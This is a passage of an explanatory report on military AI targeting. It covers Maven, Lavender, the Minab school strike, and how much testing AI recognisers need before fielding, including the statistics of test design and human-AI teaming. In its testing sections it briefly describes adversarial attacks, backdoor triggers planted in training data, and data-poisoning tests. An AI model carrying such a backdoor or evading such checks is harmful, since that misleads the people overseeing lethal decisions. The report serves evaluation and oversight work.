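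The comparison with human analysts may also be unfair, because the published percentages don't show whether people and software worked on the same images with the same definition of a correct answer. No snow figure is published for the analysts. Snow hides vehicles from people too, so comparing the software's "below 30" percent with the analysts' 84 percent probably overstates the software's disadvantage. Still, a unit that uses Maven and demonstrates it to visitors has little reason to make it look worse than it is, which makes the poor figures more believable.

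According to the review, the algorithms used in Ukraine also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The correct output in such cases depends on the task. An analyst counting losses wants the wreck labeled as a tank, while one looking for targets wants it left out or marked as destroyed.

These figures describe models from past years, and Maven's developers may have retrained them since. According to the review, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Labelling that many for every new landscape is a large job, but a major programme can do it. Whether any retraining has worked matters more now than in 2024, because Maven's software has reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Lawfare, a US publication on national security law.

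Newer public results are for different tasks. In DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force exercise, staff and AI tools were given a list of targets and had to plan attacks on them with assigned aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. Because the targets were supplied, the exercise did not test whether software can find a vehicle in snow.

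### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

Lavender, an Israeli AI system, classifies people rather than objects in images. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, says it marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They also said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check thoroughly why the system had picked someone.

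The reported fault in Lavender's training data was in the labels. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples reportedly included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If so, the model learned to find people who resembled either fighters or a broad group of Hamas-linked employees. As with the mislabelled ambulances, more data with the same labels would not have corrected this.

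Loose labels also make Lavender's error rate hard to interpret. Nover gives the rate as 10 percent in *Israel’s lethal AI*. If that applied to all 37,000 people, the system marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. But the rate depends on what the checkers counted as a correct identification. In a hypothetical review of 1,000 names, suppose they rejected 100 but accepted civil defence workers as "operatives". If one in ten of the 900 accepted names belonged to such a worker, another 90 people were not fighters, and the share wrongly marked as fighters would be 19 percent instead of 10.

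Human review might have caught some of these errors. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a digest of news coverage, reports that the review took about 20 seconds per target and that sources called it a "rubber stamp". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, notes that the military reportedly considered a 10 percent misidentification rate tolerable, and finds no indication of any process for correcting the model during operational use.

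The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before a strike. In a statement The Guardian published in 2024, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. Nover points out that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

The two descriptions may overlap more than they seem to, because a database that combines intelligence about people can also hold a score for each of them. The main disagreement is over how much officers relied on the output. Six intelligence officials support the claim that officers relied on it heavily, which is substantial testimony even without documents. The claim about the training labels comes from one unnamed person and is much less certain. No one appears to have published a comparison of Lavender's accuracy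 before and after a change in conditions, so Lavender is not a documented case of distribution shift.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Some other counts exceed 170.

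The school stood on land that had been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The US target record still described the building as part of the base. According to the investigation's preliminary findings, reported by The New York Times (2026), officers at US Central Command, which conducted the attack, used this outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the strike coordinates.

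At least one analyst noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, but the system they used was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the database kept its old entry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also relays a report that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared in commercial pictures, so either the imagery was older than reported or it showed the changes and nobody recognised them.

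A stale record is a different fault from unrepresentative training data. Training data shape a model's weights before anyone uses it, while staff or software consult a target record during use. The Minab record resembles the list of protected sites in the earlier example, which lacked a new field hospital. A vision model trained on perfectly representative images could not have corrected the record unless someone had run it on a recent picture of the site and compared the result with the database. The remedy for a stale record is to check and correct it, which requires no retraining.

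AI did play some part in preparing the strikes. Central Command staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said Maven cut work on target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to several minutes. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike to look for such faults.

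CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in one program and staff expected them in another, but each would require a different repair. If no alert existed where staff looked for one, the military needed a better tool or better training in what the tool could do. If officials overrode the alerts, a new alert would do little unless someone had the authority to stop the process.

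Removing one factor at a time, as Ladkin did for the Patriot, helps separate the possible causes. With a correct record, the school would almost certainly not have entered the process as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Without Maven, the outcome is less certain, because the record would still have been wrong. Slower work by hand might have given someone time to look at a recent image, or it might have led to the same strike. A civilian-harm team might also have caught the error, but no member of one reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. On the public evidence, AI may have contributed through speed and misplaced trust, but nobody has shown that a model mistook the school for a military building.

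A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, but the legal findings do not settle what part AI played. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the school attack and another on the same day were war crimes. The other attack scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd and killed 22 people. The reported findings do not attribute the Lamerd attack to an AI failure, so it should not be counted as one just because it was part of the same campaign.

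The Pentagon's report could answer several of these questions. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) described it as nearly complete but said that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. In late November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian news item that drew on The Atlantic, still listed the cause of the strike as undisclosed.

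### How an anecdote becomes evidence

People tend to make stronger claims about these cases as they repeat them. Bloomberg's sources said some personnel relied too much on Maven, but Hindustan Times opens its version by saying the US "relied heavily on artificial intelligence" in preparing the strike. Military Times writes that the Air Force program from 2021 scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a different sensor and did not say it took place in an operation.

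A much older story of this kind probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern that collects versions going back to 1992. In the story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and it does so perfectly. Researchers then find that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The versions contradict each other. In one, the network had learned to recognise the time of day, and in another, it had learned that the two rolls of film looked different after development. Fraser (1998) sets the story at the Pentagon in the 1980s, with 100 photographs of tanks and 100 without. Yet *Detecting Tanks*, a search for the original study, quotes a 1992 text that already calls the story a "legend" and places it in the early days of the perceptron,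 a simple neural network of the 1950s and 1960s.

The tank story has nevertheless entered a public collection of AI failures. AI Incident Database's *Incident 29* calls it "potentially apocryphal" but still lists the US government as developer, deployer and victim. Anyone who counted the database's entries without reading them would include a military AI failure that may never have occurred. Models can learn the background instead of the object, as the classifier for huskies and wolves did when it relied on snow, but the tank story adds no evidence of this.

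### What the cases leave out

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures because the operators keep the images, labels, model versions and strike records secret. In an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Jon Bateman said that the government will not tell the public what the main AI systems in the current war do, or whether they work. Much of what is known therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may be honest but see only part of an operation. They may also want to shift blame from their own office to a contractor, or from a contractor to the software.

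The publicly known cases are not a random sample. Simpson described a failed test to argue that algorithms need the right data. Lavender became known because intelligence officers talked to journalists. Vendors and armed forces have reasons to publicise successes, and they can present a selected demonstration as typical performance. These pressures work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

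Nobody outside these organisations can calculate a failure rate either, because that requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The White House claimed all of them were legitimate, while news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Dividing known mistakes by 13,000 would not give an error rate for AI, because the count doesn't show which targets a model helped select or how many of the remaining strikes hit what planners intended.

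An error rate would also need to be compared with that of similar targeting done without AI. People misidentify targets too, as they did before a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. A model that made fewer mistakes per target could still cause more harm in total if it let a force strike many more targets. For example, a force makes 5 mistakes if it strikes 100 targets with a 5 percent error rate, but 20 if it strikes 1,000 targets with a 2 percent error rate.

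The count of people killed by mistake is incomplete. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) finds that the US military admitted to its largest civilian-harm incidents in years but has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

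## How much testing is enough before fielding?

How much testing is needed depends on the claim the tests must support. No test can show that a learned model will work everywhere, but testing can support a narrower claim, such as that the vehicle recogniser labels at least 99 percent of vehicles correctly within its operating envelope. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems. Engineers can test an aircraft at a few speeds and altitudes and estimate its performance at those in between, because they know from physics how performance changes and where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a recogniser will fail.

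### What each kind of test can establish

The cheapest test runs the model alone on labelled images that developers held back from training, commonly 10 to 30 percent of the dataset. It gives error rates for each class and shows whether the model does much worse on new images than on those it learned from. It doesn't test how the model works with the drone or the analyst, or in conditions missing from the images. The result can also mislead if testers choose the wrong measure. The guidebook gives the example of a model for predicting terrorist attacks that always predicts "no attack", which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless.

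Simulation lets testers try situations that are too dangerous, rare or numerous to stage. But a learned model may rely on image details that people never notice, and the simulator's programmers may have left those details out. Testers therefore have to compare the simulator with real trials. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, writes that digital models need live data to validate and update them. A good match under some conditions does not validate the simulator for conditions where no live data exist and the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

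Hardware tests run the model on the equipment that will carry it. Developers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may label some images differently from the version that passed the first test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI systems, tells evaluators to consider this effect. Hardware tests also reveal overheating, delays and the effect of a dirty lens. They usually cover only a small part of the conditions the system is designed for, often with engineers at the controls.

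Developmental testing combines these methods, but a pass means little if the specification is wrong. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapon detector whose developer earns a bonus for catching every attack. Training would then penalize missed attacks so heavily that the detector might raise too many false alarms to be usable.

Operational testing can show whether people and software together accomplish the mission, but it is slow and expensive. A few weeks on a test range allow a limited number of trials, all in one season and against a simulated enemy who may not behave like the real one.

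In adversarial testing, testers try to make the system fail. They might cover a truck with nets, feed the model altered images or use a program that learns from each attempt which image to try next. This can expose failures in conditions that fall between those an ordinary test plan covers. It can't give a failure rate for normal use, because testers chose the cases for their difficulty. If they find nothing, they have shown only that one team found no weakness in the time it had. The National Academies give the example of a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data that makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears. Nobody can test every possible trigger, so the National Academies suggest simulating such an attack and checking whether the software that monitors the model detects it.

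For some small models, engineers can prove mathematically that a dangerous output will not occur. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. A proof also requires an exact statement of the property, and nobody has a formula for, say, what makes an image show an ambulance.

Dividing testing among separate offices can leave some risks untested. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though neither has tested whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

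### The number of trials without a failure

Let *R* be a system's reliability, the chance that it succeeds in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*<sup>n</sup>. Testers want a system that falls short of the requirement to have little chance of passing. If they accept a 5 percent chance, their confidence *C* is 95 percent, and they need

*R*<sup>n</sup> ≤ 1 − *C*.

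Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(*R*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of trials is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*), rounded up.

For 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.07, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. Other requirements give:

| Reliability to show | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
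|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Confidence here is a property of the test procedure. A system with a reliability of 99 percent or less would pass all 299 trials at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on what testers knew about the system beforehand.

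Good systems will often fail under this rule too. One with a true reliability of 99.5 percent, half the permitted failure rate, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. Testers can allow one failure if they decide to do so beforehand, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim. If they dismiss a failure as untypical after it happens, the stated confidence no longer holds.

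The 299 trials support one claim about the whole mix of conditions. Suppose the operating envelope has three kinds of ground cover, two times of day and two camera angles, or 12 combinations. Showing 99 percent reliability separately in each takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials. Each of the 12 claims would still have a 5 percent risk of error. To keep the overall risk of wrongly passing any condition below 5 percent, testers would need 546 trials per condition, or 6,552 in total. Testers can use combinatorial coverage to choose which combinations to include, but not to decide how many trials each one needs.

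Random sampling does not solve this problem. If 5 percent of the available images show snow, a random draw of 300 will contain about 15 snow images, and usually between 8 and 22. If the recogniser gets all 15 right, testers can claim only 82 percent reliability in snow at 95 percent confidence, because 0.82<sup>15</sup> is about 0.05. A model that is right on 90 percent of snow images would still get all 15 right about one time in five. Testers would need to draw about 5,980 images at random to get 299 that show snow. They would need far fewer if they looked for snow images on purpose.

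### When 300 images are not 300 trials

The formula assumes that testers draw the trials from the conditions of use, so 299 summer images support no claim about winter. It also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not help predict the result of another.

Drone video badly violates the assumption that test results are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second and follows one truck for ten seconds produces 300 images of it in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If the recogniser labels the first frame correctly, it will probably label most of the others correctly too. A tester who counted 300 separate successes would claim 99 percent reliability from a test on one vehicle.

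Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups. If each group contains *m* related images and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If a test uses 300 images, with 10 frames of each of 30 vehicles, and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the images are worth about 55 independent trials. If all the labels were correct, they would support a reliability of just under 95 percent instead of 99. If ρ were 1, the images would be worth only 30 trials, and the figure would be about 90 percent. Images can also share a flight, a camera or a labeller, so testers should first decide what counts as a separate encounter and then count encounters instead of frames.

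A force may be unable to collect that many encounters. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly gather. When it does, testers can honestly make only a weaker claim, or one that covers fewer conditions.

### Why testers need their own images

Test images from the same collection as the training images have the same gaps, as in the example of the summer flights. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a system trained on unrepresentative data may appear effective if the test data are also unrealistic.

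Splitting one collection into training and test images can also cause leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the model during training. If a program assigns video frames to the two sets at random, one frame of a truck may go into the training set and the next into the test set. The model can then get the test frame right by having memorized that truck and its background. Keeping all frames from one flight in the same set removes this leak. Splitting by region or season gives a harder and usually more informative test.

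Repeated tuning against the same test images inflates scores even if none of them leak into the training data. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, score them all on the same 300 images and keep the best. Chance typically moves a score on 300 images by about 1.7 points. If the versions made unrelated errors, the best of the 20 would score about 93 percent on average without being any better than the rest. In practice the versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a team may try hundreds of versions, which makes it larger.

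The Department of Defense manual guards against this by separating four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the weights | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking learning and adjusting settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Assessing the model once training is complete | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Evaluating operational performance on new data | Testers only |

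Developers draw validation images from the same population as the training images, and the manual allows ordinary test images to come from there too. Only the independent set has to include examples unlike the training data. It must share no instance with the other three sets, but this rule alone is weak because consecutive frames of a video count as different instances. Testers get much better evidence from other flights, other cameras and labels by other people.

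Even a secret, independent test set becomes less reliable if testers tell developers which images the model got wrong and the developers retrain on similar ones. The model will then score better on that set but may not perform better in the field. According to the manual, the set should grow over time, which helps if testers add new encounters and withhold them from developers.

It remains hard to judge whether a test set resembles the operation. The guidebook warns that a test set too similar to the training data can't show how the model handles new conditions, and that a model may fail on one that is too different without revealing much about how it would perform in use. The guidebook also says that measures for comparing data with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so for now experts have to judge.

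### What official guidance asks for

The February 2025 guidebook is non-binding advice for government test teams. It recommends that testers join a project before it becomes a formal programme, while they can still find out whether suitable data exist. It also urges them to get involved in contracts, because standard clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and clauses on "software" may not cover the trained model. A government that signs such clauses may be unable to examine what it bought.

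The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A planned grid of test points may describe the average well, but it relies on performance changing smoothly between points, so it tends to make a learned model look more predictable than it is. Adversarial search is better at finding the worst cases. The guidebook also recommends adding the model to the full system in stages, from a purely digital simulation to pre-production hardware. If a fault in the model appears late, developers may have to go back to the data and repeat much of the work. The Department of Defense (2025) followed this guidebook in September with a companion on autonomous systems.

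The manual on operational testing took effect in December 2024 and is stricter. Programme managers must give testers access to the model's training data and technical details. The test strategy must describe how the independent test set will be built and maintained, how testers will evaluate people and machine together, and how the system will be monitored for changes that call for more testing. Live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and how well its weapons work, must include attempts to deceive the model and poison its data.

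The manual does not prescribe a number of trials or a pass mark. Testers must define what is adequate for each system, using a risk assessment to guide the scope. This is sensible, since a tool that sorts maintenance records does not need the same evidence as a missile. But two programmes can both follow the manual with very different amounts of testing, so judging how thoroughly a system was tested requires reading its test plan. The manual also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI, including the language models now on military networks.

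The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) examined how the US Department of the Air Force tests AI. The committee found that nobody below the department's civilian head and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department. The chief of AI test and operations, whom the Air Force had named in 2022, lacked it too. The committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with expertise in both AI and testing and the money and staff to do the job.

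The committee also found that testers often did not know which requirements to test against, first for a model alone and then for the same model inside a larger system. It concluded that designers, testers and users had to work together far more closely and continuously than in traditional programmes. It favoured quick revisions based on user feedback over the military's process for setting requirements, which it thought would cause needless delay. This advice fits the way developers build software, but it makes it harder to gather enough trials. The 299 trials support a claim about one version of a system and one requirement, so frequent changes to either leave testers with many short tests of different things. A programme can reduce this problem by fixing the version and the claim for each release before operational testing starts.

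### Designs that need fewer trials

Testers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they come in. In a sequential test, they set two stopping rules in advance, one for accepting the system and one for rejecting it, and continue until the results meet either rule. Suppose they want to accept a system that is 99 percent reliable and reject one that is 95 percent reliable, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in each case. A conventional test with these limits takes 181 trials and allows up to four failures.

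The standard sequential method keeps a running score of how well the two reliabilities, 99% and 95%, fit the results so far. A success is slightly more likely from the better system, so it adds ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) = 0.041 to the score. A failure is five times as likely from the worse system, so it subtracts ln(5) = 1.609. Testers accept the system when the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.944 and reject it at −2.944. Without a failure, they can accept after 72 trials. Each failure adds about 39 to the number of successes they need, and two failures in the first eight trials lead to rejection. On average, testing takes about 107 trials for the better system and 64 for the worse one.

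These savings depend on the order of the trials. If the schedule begins with summer flights, testers may reach 72 successes and stop before testing the system in snow. They need to mix the conditions throughout the test or run a separate sequence for each. The system also has to stay the same from the first trial to the last. Testers need to set the stopping rules in advance, too. Without such rules, testers who look at the results every day can stop whenever the score looks good, and they will pass too many bad systems.

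A risk-based design puts most of the trials where a failure would do most harm. Suppose the programme identifies two of the 12 conditions above in which a mistake is especially likely to kill civilians. It requires 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence in those two and 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence in the other ten. The total is 2 × 299 + 10 × 22 = 818 trials instead of 3,588. The design also assumes that planners ranked the conditions correctly before the test. If they gave snow a low rank because they expected a summer campaign, 22 trials in snow would be weak evidence of reliability in a winter campaign.

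Bayesian test designs count earlier evidence. Before the test, testers express their beliefs about reliability as a probability distribution, called the prior, which they update after each trial. If they treat every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, they need 298 failure-free trials to reach a 95 percent probability that reliability exceeds 99 percent. If they already have 200 failure-free developmental trials and count them in full, they need 98 more. If they count each earlier trial as half a trial, they need 198 more.

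Testers can run fewer new trials only because they assume the earlier ones are relevant. Two hundred successes on clear ground would be a dangerous prior for a test in snow. Trials of an earlier version or under ideal conditions also deserve less weight, and no formula can settle how much less. Testers should therefore publish the result under several priors. If the system passes only under the most generous one, the pass depends on an assumption in place of trials that should have been run.

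### Testing the operator with the model

The harm a vehicle recogniser causes depends on the analyst's decisions as well as the model's labels. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, cautions that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A simple calculation shows why. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong labels that the analyst corrects, and *o* the share of its right labels that the analyst wrongly overrules. Then

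accuracy together = *m*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *m*)*c*.

Here are two invented versions of the recogniser:

| | Model accuracy | Errors the analyst corrects | Right labels the analyst overrules | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 20% | 2% | 90.2% |
| Version B | 85% | 70% | 2% | 93.8% |

Version B makes more mistakes than Version A, but they are obvious ones, such as calling a barn a tank. Version A's mistakes look plausible, so the analyst misses most of them. A programme that compared the models without the analyst would choose Version A, even though it gives worse results in use.

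Experiments have found differences of this kind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Two of their examples involve AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
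| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at identifying birds and at judging hotel reviews, but people working with it were right 90 percent of the time on the birds and 69 percent on the reviews. A likely reason is that people who were already good at identifying birds could tell when to ignore the AI, while those judging hotel reviews could not. The results show that a model's accuracy is not enough to predict the accuracy of the person using it. Neither task was military, so the figures do not predict how an intelligence analyst would perform.

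The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The guidebook adds that testers should use representative users rather than engineers, contractors or crews chosen for their skill. They should also measure whether users trust the system more in conditions where it deserves more trust, and include sudden peaks in workload in the tests.

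The pace has to be realistic as well. If staff will have 20 seconds for each target, as officers reported for Lavender, a test that gives them five minutes measures a different process. Testers should also plant wrong labels among the right ones, since a test with only correct output can't show whether analysts catch errors. Testers can also compare analysts who use the model with analysts who work without it on equivalent cases, to see whether the model improves anything.

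Related trials are a problem in these tests too. Three analysts who each judge 100 vehicles produce 300 decisions, but if one of them trusts the model too much, that can affect a third of the results. To learn how a force will use the system, testers need many analysts from different units, each of whom must take time away from other duties.

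## What is gained and lost when testing is shortened?

Testing delays a system's benefits as well as its faults. While testers run 299 trials of a recogniser, units in the field rely on what they already have, perhaps an older model or analysts who watch hours of video unaided. If the new system makes fewer mistakes, each month of delay allows some mistakes that it would have prevented. Nobody investigates those as test failures, so they are easy to overlook when deciding how long to test.

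### The case for speed

In December 2025, GAO noted that 79 major US weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in a 2019 count. A vision model chosen 12 years before it reached a unit would be obsolete. Programmes often blame delays on problems that testers found, but skipping the tests would have left those problems in the weapons. A stronger criticism of testing is that it often finds problems late, after developers have settled the design and built hardware around it.

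Field use also reveals faults that test ranges miss. Israeli crews exposed the Patriot's clock error in 1991 by recording data from their own batteries in wartime. Combat can provide evidence that a weapon works, too. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that they worked as intended and that DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, then stopped overseeing the weapon. If the drops are treated as independent trials, 14 successes alone show with 95 percent confidence only that the bomb is at least about 81 percent reliable. Earlier tests of the bomb add to that evidence, and engineers can predict how a bomb will behave in new conditions much better than they can predict how a learned model will.

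Opponents also change during testing. Announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, a war that tanks and artillery dominated at first. If an enemy changes its camouflage every few months, a year-long test measures performance against camouflage the enemy no longer uses. One response is to retrain models on battlefield data, as Ukraine does.

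The case for shortening testing is strongest when users can see a mistake at once and undo it, as when a supply drone flies to the wrong depot. It is much weaker for a model that proposes targets, because a unit may never learn that a strike hit the wrong vehicle.

### How long a test is worth the wait

An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a sound version of the recogniser would prevent 4 mistaken strikes a month compared with the present method, while a faulty version would cause 10 extra ones. There is a 20 percent chance that the new version is faulty. A test would detect the fault 80 percent of the time, and without a test the units would take six months to notice it. On average, testing then prevents

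0.20 × 0.80 × 10 × 6 = 9.6 mistaken strikes.

During each month of waiting, an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 mistaken strikes occur that a sound version would have prevented. The test is worth waiting for if it takes less than 9.6 ÷ 3.2 = 3 months.

The answer depends heavily on how soon the units would notice a fault by themselves:

| Time to notice the fault in use | Mistaken strikes the test prevents | Longest test worth the wait |
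|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 | About 2 weeks |
| 6 months | 9.6 | 3 months |
| 2 years | 38.4 | 12 months |

A force therefore has good reason to test for less time if it records outcomes and can quickly withdraw a model, and reason to test for longer if it doesn't check what it hit. Cutting both testing and monitoring is worst, because cutting either one makes the other more necessary.

### Limited release and wide release

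People who argue for rapid iteration often mean a limited first release, in which developers give an early version to a few units, correct it based on the results and then extend its use. This differs from sending that early version to every unit without evidence that it works, although both count as fast fielding.

If the faulty recogniser goes to a tenth of the units, it causes one extra mistaken strike a month instead of ten. If those units notice the fault after a month, the total is one extra mistaken strike, compared with 60 if every unit gets the recogniser and nobody notices for six months.

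A rare fault also has fewer chances to appear in a small release. If a fault affects one encounter in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once is 26 percent in 300 encounters and 95 percent in 3,000. So if a few units see no faults in the first month, the model probably has no common faults, but it could still have rare ones. The next release should be larger but still limited. If the model will later go to units that work in snow, the first release should include some of those units.

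Limited release works as a test only if someone can tell which outputs were wrong and has the authority to stop the release. Units using the model also need another way to do the job without it. Otherwise commanders will be reluctant to withdraw the model even when the evidence shows it performs badly.

This kind of iteration does not require fewer testers. GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated cycles and collect comments from users throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, members of the Senate and House armed services committees wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

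### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the new approach in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. The administration now uses that name for the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. He does not estimate either risk, and which one is greater could easily differ between a tool that drafts reports and one that proposes targets.

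Its best-known provision concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models that companies sell. Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The order requires the ability to deploy quickly, but it does not oblige every unit to switch to every new model. The 30-day standard is also to be a primary criterion for future purchases, which gives vendors a strong reason to meet it.

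In thirty days, testers can run a model on thousands of prepared questions or images, but they probably cannot recruit analysts from many units, train them and watch them use the model under realistic pressure unless everything has been prepared in advance.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those that department policy imposes but the law does not. Testing is on a list of "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, security approval, contracting and hiring. The clause that lets the board waive requirements neither mentions nor excludes testing, so the natural reading is that the board can waive testing rules that rest only on policy.

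*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that investigates government waste, explains that the law still bars a major weapon from going beyond limited production until Congress has received the operational test report. The weapon's maker is not allowed to take part in those tests. However, this requirement covers only programmes above a certain cost and others that the defense secretary designates as major. A licence for a commercial language model, or a new version of a vehicle recogniser, may not fall into either group. The rules on independent test sets and on testing people with the model come from a department manual, so the board could in principle waive them.

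Programme leaders must also report monthly on how fast they deploy, and measures of usage and mission impact will largely decide future funding. Mission impact could include mistakes, but the strategy does not require anyone to count them. A leader who finds a fault and delays release will immediately look worse on the speed measures, while the benefit of the delay may never be measured.

Few results are public. The strategy required first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months, by 9 July. In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. Access has grown faster, with the department increasing the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May.

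### What Memorandum 11 requires

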